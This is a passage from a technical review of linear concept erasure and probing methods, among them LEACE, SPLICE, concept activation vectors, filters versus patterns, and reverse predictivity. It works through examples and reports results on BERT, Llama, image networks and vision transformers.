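Let d = μ₁ − μ₀ be the difference between the class means, with the activations centred on zero. A linear map P changes this difference to Pd, so it erases the concept if and only if Pd = 0. Many maps do this, and LEACE uses the one with the smallest mean squared change, E‖Px − x‖².

Whitening the activations with W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix, makes that map easy to find. Rotate the whitened coordinates, which are uncorrelated, so that the first one points along Wd. The class averages now differ only in the first coordinate, so the map has to ignore it. Changing any of the others would only add to the error. The best map therefore deletes the first coordinate, leaves the rest alone and undoes the whitening. For two classes and any overall mean μ, this gives:

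r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·d)] d, where w = Σ⁻¹d

The formula measures the concept with one vector and changes it with another, much as Park and colleagues did for gender. The measuring vector, w, is the direction of the least-squares probe, and LEACE subtracts along d, the difference of means. An orthogonal projection that uses d for both also makes the averages equal, but it usually moves the activations further. The two methods are the same when the activations are already whitened. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that, under the same condition, LEACE is also equivalent to deleting a steering vector, a direction used to change a model's behaviour.

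For a concept with k values, LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions. When Belrose and colleagues used it to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, it removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and the tags were still partly predictable.

### Surgeons and nurses

Suppose a network represents each biography as two numbers, (profession, gender). Profession is 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The two numbers agree for 80 per cent of people. The average man is then at (0.6, 1) and the average woman at (−0.6, −1), so the difference between these averages points 31 degrees away from the gender axis, toward profession.

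The least-squares and maximum-margin probes both have the clean direction (0, 1). LEACE measures gender, g, along this direction and subtracts 0.6g from the first coordinate and g from the second, so (p, g) becomes (p − 0.6g, 0).

| Person | Share | Activation | After INLP's first step | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| male surgeon | 40% | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| female surgeon | 10% | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.6, 0) |
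| male nurse | 10% | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1.6, 0) |
| female nurse | 40% | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.4, 0) |

INLP removes profession along with gender here, even though it starts with the clean probe. Its first projection deletes the gender coordinate and leaves profession unchanged. Because profession still predicts gender for 80 per cent of people, INLP trains a second probe, which finds profession, and the second projection leaves zero for everyone. To hide gender from linear probes in one step, a method has to delete the mixed direction, because the genders' averages differ along it.

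After LEACE, men and women both average zero, and the sign of the first coordinate still gives everyone's profession. But its value now varies within a profession, with male surgeons at 0.4 and female surgeons at 1.6. The people who fit the correlation end up close to the boundary, where a little noise could push them across it. If the two numbers agreed for 95 per cent of people, male surgeons would be at 0.1, and at 100 per cent everyone would be at zero and the information about profession would be lost.

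Reducing a trained linear probe to a constant guess is also a weak standard, because other linear rules can still predict gender. After LEACE, guessing "man" whenever the first coordinate is positive is right for 80 per cent of people. Training with the logistic loss would not find this rule, because there are a quarter as many exceptions but each is four times as far from zero, on the wrong side. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that AUROC has the same problem. A probe fitted to the erased data gives everyone the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5, yet ranking people by the first coordinate gives 0.64. A nonlinear probe could recover everyone's gender, since all four values in the table are different.

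### Results on the biographies

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the last layer of BERT, which they had not trained on the biographies. After LEACE removed one dimension, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. It still did better than chance after INLP removed 100 dimensions.

Accuracy at predicting the 28 professions fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. For each profession, the researchers measured bias as the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified women and men in that profession. The typical gap (the root mean square over professions) fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

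Refitting the profession classifier on the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent, but it also raised the gap to 0.158. About two thirds of the earlier reduction in the gap disappeared, although the activations had not changed. LEACE guarantees that a linear score has the same average for men and women overall, but the gap compares men and women in the same profession, where the averages can still differ. In the example, LEACE itself separates male from female surgeons.

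### Preserving the covariance with profession

LEACE doesn't use the profession labels, so it can't tell which parts of the activation the main task needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, added them. Their method, SPLICE (SPLINCE in later papers), keeps LEACE's requirement that P Cov(x, z) = 0 for the concept z and adds a second one for the task label y:

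P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

Among the maps that meet both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the activations least. Such a map exists as long as the two covariances don't point in the same direction.

In the example, the covariance of the activation with profession is (1, 0.6). LEACE reduces it to (0.64, 0). SPLICE restores it by mapping each person to (p − 0.6g) × (1.56, 0.94), which puts male surgeons at about (0.63, 0.38) and female surgeons at (2.5, 1.5). LEACE also leaves each person with p − 0.6g, and SPLICE only scales that number up and places it along another direction. SPLICE therefore recovers no information about profession, and it moves the activations further.

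Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove in general that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier refitted without a penalty makes the same predictions after either. The choice of projection matters only if the classifier is not refitted, or if it is refitted with a penalty on its weights, because the penalty favours signals at a larger scale.

For their main test, the researchers fine-tuned BERT to tell professors from other people and removed gender from its representations. They varied the share of biographies that described either a male professor or a woman who was not a professor from 50 to 90 per cent, then tested on biographies in which gender and profession were uncorrelated. With a tuned ridge penalty, SPLICE had higher accuracy than LEACE and the orthogonal projection when the correlation was strong, overall and in the worst-performing group. At 90 per cent,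 SPLICE kept all of the squared length of the covariance with profession, while LEACE kept 7 per cent and the orthogonal projection 0.1 per cent. These figures exaggerate how much information the other two methods lost, because SPLICE's accuracy advantage vanished when the researchers made the penalty very small.

On the full dataset, with all 28 professions and the natural correlation, SPLICE made almost no difference.

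| Method | Accuracy, old classifier | Gap | Accuracy, refitted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 81.3% | 14.2 | 81.6% | 14.2 |
| Orthogonal projection | 78.4% | 13.3 | 81.5% | 12.9 |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 | 81.6% | 13.1 |
| SPLICE | 81.1% | 12.4 | 81.6% | 13.3 |

The gap, measured here in percentage points, shrinks much less than it did for Belrose and colleagues. The two papers prepared BERT differently and may also have averaged the gap differently, so the sizes aren't directly comparable.

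SPLICE is more clearly useful in language models, where refitting the last layer is rarely practical. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tried to stop Llama models from choosing "he" or "she" by stereotype ("plumber") while keeping the effect of words that state a gender ("waitress"). In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59. LEACE cut this factor to 0.85 and SPLICE to 0.79, both close to the neutral value of 1. The corresponding factor for stated gender fell from 15.7 to 12.1 with LEACE but rose to 24.3 with SPLICE. SPLICE therefore made the model rely more on stated gender, which shows that preserving a covariance does not guarantee preserving behaviour. In Llama 3 8B, the factor for stated gender fell under both methods, from 19.0 to 13.4 with SPLICE and 7.7 with LEACE.

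### How much of a concept one direction holds

Erasing a concept completely is a poor test of whether a method has found the concept's own direction. In the example, deleting the true gender axis leaves profession, which still predicts gender, so the correct axis would fail the test. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument with verbs. If a text used "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, the verb would reveal the number, so removing all information about number would also require removing the verb.

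They break the correlation artificially by splitting each activation into its part in the proposed concept subspace and the remainder, then combining the concept part from one context with the remainder from another. They use the language model's next-word predictions to see what each part contributes, so they don't need a probe. An ideal concept subspace meets four criteria.

- **Erasure:** the remainder carries no information about the concept.
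- **Encapsulation:** the concept part carries all of it.
- **Containment:** once the concept's value is known, the concept part says nothing more about the next word.
- **Stability:** the remainder keeps all the other information about the next word.

Guerner and colleagues divided each criterion by the information in the whole activation, giving a ratio that should be 1. They then scored the one-dimensional subspace that LEACE finds for verbal number, the difference between "walks" and "walk".

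| Model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |

The direction alone carried about half of the information about number, and the remainder of the representation carried almost a quarter. The rest of the information appeared in neither part alone. Removing the direction left other information mostly intact, but the direction also carried some information that wasn't about number. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether LEACE had picked up a correlated feature or whether the models encode number partly nonlinearly.

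Half of the concept information was enough to control the verb. Replacing the concept part with one from a singular or plural context made the models choose the matching verb form almost as reliably as they had chosen the correct form before the intervention. The same intervention failed for grammatical gender in a French GPT-2, where encapsulation was only 0.34.

### What correlation makes inseparable

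SPLICE cannot stop female surgeons from scoring differently from male ones, and He and colleagues proved that no other method can either if it hides gender from linear probes and keeps a linear signal for profession. Suppose some linear score depended, on average, only on profession. In the example, 80 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women are surgeons, so the average man's score would differ from the average woman's by:

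(0.8 − 0.2) × (average score of surgeons − average score of nurses)

Erasure requires this difference to be zero. Since 0.8 and 0.2 differ, that can happen only if surgeons and nurses have the same average score, which would erase profession too.

The alternative is to erase gender only within each profession, which He and colleagues do by giving LEACE the differences between men and women who share a profession, instead of the overall difference. In the example, this turns (p, g) into (p, 0.6p). Profession stays intact, and male and female surgeons become identical, but one can still guess gender correctly from profession 80 per cent of the time.

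He and colleagues compared the two approaches on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to remove was the presence of a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and patients with a tube became harder to diagnose than those without one, like the male surgeons at 0.4. Erasing within each diagnosis lowered the AUROC only to 0.865. Attackers who knew the diagnosis could detect the tube about equally well after either method, with an AUROC of 0.77. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly correlated, the advantage of erasing within each class was small and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

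Both methods leave nonlinear information behind. In the face photographs, after LEACE, attackers that included a small neural network still detected the erased attribute among people with the same task label, with an average AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90. *MUtE* (2026) calls general nonlinear erasure an open problem, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests a method for it on the same biographies. He and colleagues also proved that the conflict exists without the restriction to linear probes, so even a perfect method would face it. If the activations reveal nothing about gender on their own but reveal something about profession, they must also reveal something about gender to anyone who already knows the profession.

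## Artefacts in medical images, and why classifier weights differ from a concept's direction

Photographs of skin lesions often contain things unrelated to the diagnosis, such as plasters, rulers and ink marks. A network trained to detect skin cancer may rely on these artefacts if they are more common with one diagnosis than another. To test for this and correct it, researchers look for the artefact's direction in activation space. A probe that labels the artefact correctly is not enough, because its direction also has to be right.

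### Concept activation vectors

The usual tool is the concept activation vector, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find a vector for stripes, a researcher collects images of striped things and random images, runs both through the network, and fits a linear classifier to the activations at one layer. The concept activation vector v is the classifier's weight vector scaled to length 1, so it is the direction of a linear probe.

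Kim and colleagues used the vector to ask whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. If a(x) is the activation for image x and h is the rest of the network, which turns the activation into a score for "zebra", the sensitivity to stripes is:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

S(x) is the rate at which the zebra score rises when the activation moves along v. The TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. A score near 0.5 suggests the concept has no consistent effect.

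Any two sets of images, even arbitrary ones, yield some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with new random images, and kept a concept only if its TCAV scores differed significantly from 0.5. This rules out meaningless vectors, but a vector that mixes the concept with the same confound in every run would still pass. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. They took this as a sign that the vector matched the concept, but it also suggests that the vector partly represents the clothes chief executives wear.

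### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had already encountered the same problem in brain recordings. They often fit a classifier to measurements from many electrodes or brain regions and assumed that large weights marked the places involved in a mental process. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed that this inference fails and warned that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut the wrong tissue.

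They distinguished a filter, the vector that extracts a signal from the measurements, from a pattern, the vector that describes how the signal appears in them. A probe's weights are a filter, while the direction in which a concept moves the activations is a pattern. LEACE measures gender with a filter and subtracts it along a pattern.

To see why they differ, let the label t be 1 or −1 equally often, and suppose that the activation is

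x = ta + ε

where a is the concept's direction and ε is everything else. Assume that ε has mean zero and covariance Σ, and that it is independent of t, so it contains distractors but no confounds. The probe's score, leaving out the offset, is then:

w·x = t(w·a) + w·ε

The probe separates the classes well if the first term is large compared with the spread of the second, which means that (w·a)² / (wᵀΣw) should be as large as possible. The length of w makes no difference to this ratio, so we can fix w·a = 1 and minimise wᵀΣw. At the minimum, Σw is proportional to a, which gives:

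w ∝ Σ⁻¹a

The best weights therefore depend on the distractors' covariance as well as on the concept. The covariance of the activations with the label does not:

Cov(x, t) = a Var(t) + Cov(ε, t) = a

The last step holds because t has variance 1 and is independent of ε. With two classes, this covariance points along the difference between the class means.

The filter and the pattern have the same direction only if a is an eigenvector of Σ. This is always true when the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction. Otherwise the filter turns towards directions with less noise. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) illustrates this with two groups of points whose means stay fixed while the noise becomes more correlated. As the correlation increases, the probe rotates further from the difference of means and becomes more accurate.

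Haufe and colleagues also proved that each filter has a unique pattern, provided that the remaining noise is uncorrelated with the filter's output. For a single probe with weight vector w, the pattern is Σₓw divided by the variance of the probe's score, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of the pattern measures how strongly one activation coordinate varies with the score, so researchers can recover the pattern from a probe they have already fitted.

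### A pure score from a mixed direction

In one of their examples, one electrode records the signal of interest, t, plus a heartbeat, d, and a second electrode records only the heartbeat. The activation is therefore (t + d, d), where d is standard normal noise independent of t. Changing t moves only the first coordinate, so the concept's direction is (1, 0).

| Weights | Score | Accuracy | Angle from the concept's direction |
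|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | t | 100% | 45° |
| (1, 0) | t + d | 84% | 0° |

The weights (1, −1) subtract the heartbeat and return t exactly. The second electrode gets as much weight as the first, although it carries no information about t on its own. Reading along the concept's own direction gives t + d, which has the wrong sign when the heartbeat is larger than t and opposite in sign. This happens 16 per cent of the time, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1. As in the tense example, the direction that isolates the concept differs from the concept's own direction.

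A monitor that reports t should therefore use (1, −1), while an intervention that changes t should use (1, 0), which does not change the heartbeat.

Converting the filter to a pattern works here. The activations have variances 2 and 1 and covariance 1, so multiplying the filter (1, −1) by their covariance matrix gives the pattern (1, 0).

The filter also changes when only the noise changes. If each electrode also had independent noise with a variance of 1, the best weights would be (2, −1), about 27 degrees from the concept's direction. With a variance of 3, they would be (4, −1), about 14 degrees away. Two researchers could therefore fit good probes for the same concept in the same network but get different directions because their datasets contain different distractors.

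An irrelevant channel can even get the largest weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the classes differ only in the first of two channels, but the best weights are (1, 2). The score's correlation with the label is 0.92 with these weights and 0.83 with the first channel alone.

They also simulated 64 channels with a weak signal, a distractor six times as strong and additional noise, and compared each estimate with the true pattern. The logistic regression weights had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern without a penalty, and 0.65 or 0.76 with two kinds of penalty. Converting the weights to patterns raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99, and the covariance of each channel with the label did equally well. All the classifiers gave large weights to a corner of the grid that contained only the distractor. These weights were stable across simulations, so a significance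 test would have given a false positive there.

### When the difference of means is mixed too

So far we have assumed that the distractor is independent of the concept. Suppose instead that the heart beats harder when t = 1, so that d has a mean of 0.5t and the same spread as before. The average activation is now (1.5, 0.5) for t = 1 and (−1.5, −0.5) for t = −1. The difference of means points along (1.5, 0.5), about 18 degrees from the concept's direction, which is still (1, 0). With more data, we would only estimate this mixed direction more precisely.

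Converting the filter into a pattern does not help. The weights (1, −1) still return t exactly, but multiplying them by the new covariance matrix gives (1.5, 0.5) again, because the pattern describes everything that varies with the score, including the confound.

The difference of means is also a mixed probe in this case. It is right 89 per cent of the time, but its accuracy would fall to 77 per cent if the heartbeat became independent of t again. The weights (1, −1) are 100 per cent accurate in both settings, but only because the second electrode measures the confound perfectly. Haufe and colleagues acknowledged that when two brain processes occur together, a map for one will also highlight the other, and they saw no way to tell from the data alone whether the brain or the experiment had linked them.

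Better data can sometimes remove the confound. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that a difference of means for an image artefact will generally mix the artefact with features of the diagnosis unless all the images have the same diagnosis. Comparing melanomas with and without a ruler avoids that mixture, but it does not remove other differences between the two groups, such as those that arise if one clinic took all the photographs with rulers.

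### Timestamps, bright radiographs and synthetic birds

In real networks, researchers rarely know a concept's true direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, made it measurable by inserting the concept themselves. They used three image datasets:

- **Skin lesions:** they added a timestamp to 1 per cent of the melanoma images in a set of 25,331 photographs.
- **Hand radiographs:** the task was to estimate a child's bone age in five groups, and they brightened 20 per cent of the images in one group.
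- **Synthetic birds:** each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and all other parts varied at random.

They trained three standard image networks, VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, on each dataset. They made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, which for the birds meant replacing the defining part with another. The change in activation between the two images is the true direction for that pair, and a vector's alignment is its average cosine similarity to these changes.

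The difference of means was significantly better aligned with the concept's direction than the weights of a support vector machine, a maximum-margin classifier, in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets. The classifier was better at separating images with and without the concept, as the theory predicts. Rescaling the activations beforehand improved the classifiers' alignment, but the difference of means remained better aligned.

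Scaling affects a classifier's weights and a concept's direction in opposite ways. If one coordinate becomes ten times larger, the concept's movement along it and the difference of means also become ten times larger, but the weight from unpenalised logistic regression becomes ten times smaller, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

The alignment measure does favour the difference of means, because the average change over many pairs is itself a difference of means, between the images with the concept and the same images without it. The measure still fits the question, since a concept's direction is the direction in which the concept moves the activations. However, inserting a timestamp changes nothing else in the image, so the result is weak evidence about concepts that come with their own confounds.

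### Effects on sensitivity tests and corrections

A wrong direction can produce a wrong TCAV score. Pahde and colleagues showed this with a two-dimensional model that ignores the concept because its weights are at right angles to the concept's direction. The measured sensitivity was correctly zero when they used the difference of means, but when they used the classifier's weights it was positive or negative depending on the direction of the distractor.

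The synthetic birds allow a similar check on real networks. The defining part is the only valid clue to a bird's class, so a network that recognises the class must be sensitive to that part. Pahde and colleagues measured how far the TCAV score was from 0.5, a distance that can be at most 0.5. The difference of means reached this maximum in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, but the classifiers did not. In ResNet18, every method reached it. The measure ignores the sign, so a vector that always gave the wrong sign would also reach the maximum. In VGG16, noise in the classifier's vector did make the sensitivity negative for some images of wings.

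The choice of direction also mattered when Pahde and colleagues tried to make the networks ignore the artefacts. They fine-tuned each network with an extra penalty, (∇h(a(x)) · v)², on its sensitivity to movement along v. They then inserted the artefact into every test image and measured accuracy. The table compares the difference of means with the best of four classifiers in each row.

| Network | Images | Uncorrected | Best classifier | Difference of means |
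|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | hand radiographs | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| VGG16 | skin lesions | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet18 | hand radiographs | 48% | 74% | 67% |
| ResNet18 | skin lesions | 54% | 60% | 73% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | hand radiographs | 46% | 50% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | skin lesions | 55% | 55% | 61% |

The difference of means did best in five of the six cases. Pahde and colleagues suggest that in the other case, other useful signals may be correlated with the artefact's direction. The corrections sometimes lowered accuracy on clean images. With the difference of means, ResNet18's accuracy on clean skin images fell from 84 to 76 per cent, and EfficientNet-B0's on clean radiographs fell from 79 to 74 per cent. The classifiers' vectors could also lower accuracy. With the support vector machine, VGG16's accuracy on clean radiographs fell from 78 to 69 per cent.

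The effects were smaller with real artefacts. On test images with plasters pasted onto them, VGG16's accuracy rose from 75 to 79 per cent with the difference of means and to 78 per cent with the best classifiers. For EfficientNet-B0, which had hardly relied on plasters, the difference of means lowered accuracy from 82 to 79 per cent. Pahde and colleagues warn that the automatic procedure used to cut out the plasters makes errors.

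They consider a classifier's weights better than the difference of means for detecting whether a concept is present.

### Probes trained without the concept

Ordinary photographs contain confounds that no one inserted. Horses tend to appear in pastures and boats on water, so a probe could learn the surroundings instead of the object. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested for this in *Probing the Probes*, using 148 kinds of object in ResNet50, an image network.

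They first trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as horses, using 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 images without horses that the probe had misclassified as containing one, and trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without horses. Neither set of training images for the second probe contained a horse, yet such probes averaged 74 per cent accuracy when tested on the real concept, compared with 81 per cent for the standard probes. The average cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets.

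Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues concluded that much of a standard probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. Their experiment shows that a probe trained without any examples of its concept can be fairly accurate, but the way they chose the false positives weakens the rest of their argument. They selected these images for their high scores on the first probe, so a second probe trained on them would tend to point in a similar direction even if the first probe had found the pure direction of the concept and its errors were random noise.

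Their more direct evidence comes from three kinds of alignment metric. Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after they replace each test image's background with a random one that doesn't contain the concept. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions to the probe's score that comes from the object's part of the image. Augmentation robustness measures how little the activation moves along the probe direction v after a change that shouldn't matter, such as flipping the image or replacing its background. It equals 1 minus the average of |v·Δz| / ‖Δz‖, where Δz is the change in activation.

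| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Trained on object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.23 | 0.99 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, so the first two probes lost most of their ability to detect the object when the background changed. The unnatural look of the edited images may explain some of this loss. The probe in the last row, which learned to match the object's outline at each position in the image, lost much less accuracy but started from a low level. The robustness figures are harder to interpret because a random direction in a space with so many dimensions would also score close to 1.

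The difference of means did worst on all three alignment metrics in the table, despite its good results with inserted timestamps. These findings are compatible because a timestamp comes without a background, while the average image of a horse contains a lot of grass. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues add that counterexamples have little influence on an average. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one on a beach barely changes the average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that image. Consistent with this, logistic regression became more accurate with more training images, but the difference of means did not.

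Using the same weights at every position in the image raised the hard accuracy of logistic regression to 57.1 per cent and that of the outline probe to 60.7 per cent. None of the probes came close to full alignment, but moving activations along the vector for "dog" still raised the network's scores for dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, whichever method had produced the vector. It raised the scores for most unrelated classes about 50 per cent of the time.

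### Detection and steering in language models

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of vector on a larger scale in language models. It tested 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training texts per concept. The detection test measured how well a method ranked texts with the concept above texts without it, including some that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the researchers added a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while the model answered an instruction. Another language model then gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single low rating pulls it down.

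| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference of means and the logistic probe did not differ significantly at detection. A classifier's theoretical advantage may be small in practice when it has to estimate thousands of weights from a few texts. The task was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

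The training data also contained a confound, because GPT-4o-mini generated the texts with the concept and the Gemma models generated the texts without it. A difference of means between the two sets can therefore include differences between the models' writing. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a related problem on other data, where difference-of-means vectors covered a broad mixture of topics that could be split into more specific directions.

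The difference of means scored more than twice as high as the logistic probe at steering, and it did better at all four layers. This fits the distinction between filters and patterns, although Wu and colleagues did not measure the concepts' true directions. Neither vector steered well, however, and asking for the concept in a prompt worked far better than both. Wu and colleagues also designed a method, ReFT-r1, that trains a single direction for both detection and steering. It scored more than twice as high as the difference of means at steering and detected the concepts about equally well.

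## Object positions in images, and how much a readable concept shows

A linear probe can read some concepts from a network that has learned nothing, if the network computes enough different functions of its input. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) studied this problem in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, using the positions of people and animals in cartoon scenes. They also measured how much of the variation in the activations comes from the concept, which a probe's accuracy does not measure.

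A position is a number, so the probe is a regression. Its score is R², the share of a quantity's variance that the predictions account for. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The forward fit is the R² for predicting positions from activations.

### Why random features can be enough

Suppose an image depends on a position z between −1 and 1, and each activation coordinate is a wave, cos(wz + b), with random w and b. No single wave gives the position, but a weighted sum of many waves can come close to any smooth curve, including the straight line z. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so it can come close to reading out the position. Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), used random features in this way so that fast linear methods could replace slower nonlinear ones.

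Kutluozen and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives a number of features that is sufficient. Let ψ_ω(x) be a feature with random parameters ω (here w and b), and suppose that some weights β(ω) make z an average over all such features:

z(x) = E[β(ω)ψ_ω(x)]

A network with d random features contains a sample from this average. A probe that gives the i-th feature the weight β(ωᵢ)/d therefore outputs a sample average, which becomes more precise as d grows. If no feature exceeds K in size and the mean of β² is at most B², the expected squared error is at most K²B²/d. For k quantities, the total error is then at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever

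d ≥ kK²B² / (εδ)

The last step uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its average. With two positions, K = B = 1, an error of 0.01 and a probability of 95 per cent, the formula requires 4,000 features. Quantities that are harder to build from the features have a larger B and require more features.

The proposition shows only that suitable weights exist in a wide enough network. A real network may not be wide enough, and a researcher may not have enough data to find the weights. Control tasks do not address this concern, because they test how much a probe can memorise, not how many functions it can read from the network.

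Language models show a similar effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared probes on BERT with probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers. The other layers may still hold information about parts of speech, since much of it is available from the identity of each word and survives random layers.

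### A linear world model and three tests

Two positions that vary independently fill a square. A network could represent them as a flat image of that square, with little else in its activations. It could also bend the square through hundreds of other dimensions, with a probe finding the one angle from which it still looks flat. Kutluozen and colleagues call the flat case a linear world model. They write the activation f(x) as

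f(x) = Wz̃(x) + μ + ε(x)

where z̃ contains the chosen concepts, rescaled to have variance 1 and no correlation with each other, μ is the average activation, and ε is everything that is linearly uncorrelated with the concepts. The network is a linear world model with residual level σ² if the mean squared length of ε is at most σ² times ‖W‖², the variance that the concepts account for. One can write any network's activations in this form, so the definition only has force when σ² is small.

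The first test, reverse predictivity, turns the probe around and predicts the activations from the concepts. The resulting R², the reverse fit, is the concepts' share of the total variance:

reverse fit = ‖W‖² / (‖W‖² + E‖ε‖²)

Muzellec and Kar (2025) introduced the measure in *Reverse Predictivity* to compare artificial networks with the macaque visual cortex. They found that two monkeys' brains predicted each other about equally well, but predictions between networks and brains were better in one direction than the other.

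The second test uses principal components. The first component is the direction in which a set of activations varies most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. A few components often account for most of the variance. Since r independent positions can account for at most r dimensions of the activations, the reverse fit cannot exceed the share of variance in the first r components. Kutluozen and colleagues call this share the ceiling. To compute their second measure, spectral concentration, they find the fraction of each of these r components that a linear function of the concepts explains, then average the fractions with equal weight.

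For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, (z, d), where z is a position with variance 1 and d is an independent distractor with variance 9. The probe (1, 0) reads z perfectly, so the forward fit is 1, but the reverse fit is only 1/10. The first principal component is the distractor's axis, so the ceiling is 0.9 and the spectral concentration is 0.

In the third test, researchers train the probe on images in one visual style and apply it to images in another. Kutluozen and colleagues treat high scores on all three tests as necessary for a linear world model of the chosen concepts, but such scores do not establish one.

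### Random and trained networks in a simulation

The researchers first tried the tests on a network whose inputs they controlled completely. They drew two numbers at random from a square, turned them into 256 random waves, and fed the waves to a small nonlinear network. One version kept its random weights. The others learned to report the two numbers through a linear output layer, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. These are the results for networks with 1,024 features:

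| Network | Forward fit | Reverse fit | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random network reached a forward fit near 1 with only about 100 features, so probe accuracy could not distinguish it from the trained networks, but the reverse fit could. Weight decay caused the difference between the two trained networks, probably because reading a number from a low-variance direction takes large output weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training with it favors giving the numbers more of the network's variance.

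The other measures separated the networks less clearly at this size. The random network reached about 80 per cent of its ceiling, and its spectral concentration was 0.71. Its reverse fit also comes partly from the input, since the two numbers already explained 25 per cent of the variance of the random waves.

### Six vision models and twelve positions

To study real networks, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Each figure's position varies within its own lane and is described by two numbers, so each scene has twelve position values. The program chooses these positions independently of one another. The set has 10,000 images of an underwater world with a dolphin and a turtle, and 10,000 of a western world with two horses.

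All six pretrained models are transformers. The DINO models learned from images without labels, DeiT from labelled images, and CLIP from images with captions. Each cell gives the result for the pretrained model, then for the same architecture with random weights. Transfer is the correlation between predicted and true positions in the style the probe was not trained on.

| Model | Forward fit | Reverse fit | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
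|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
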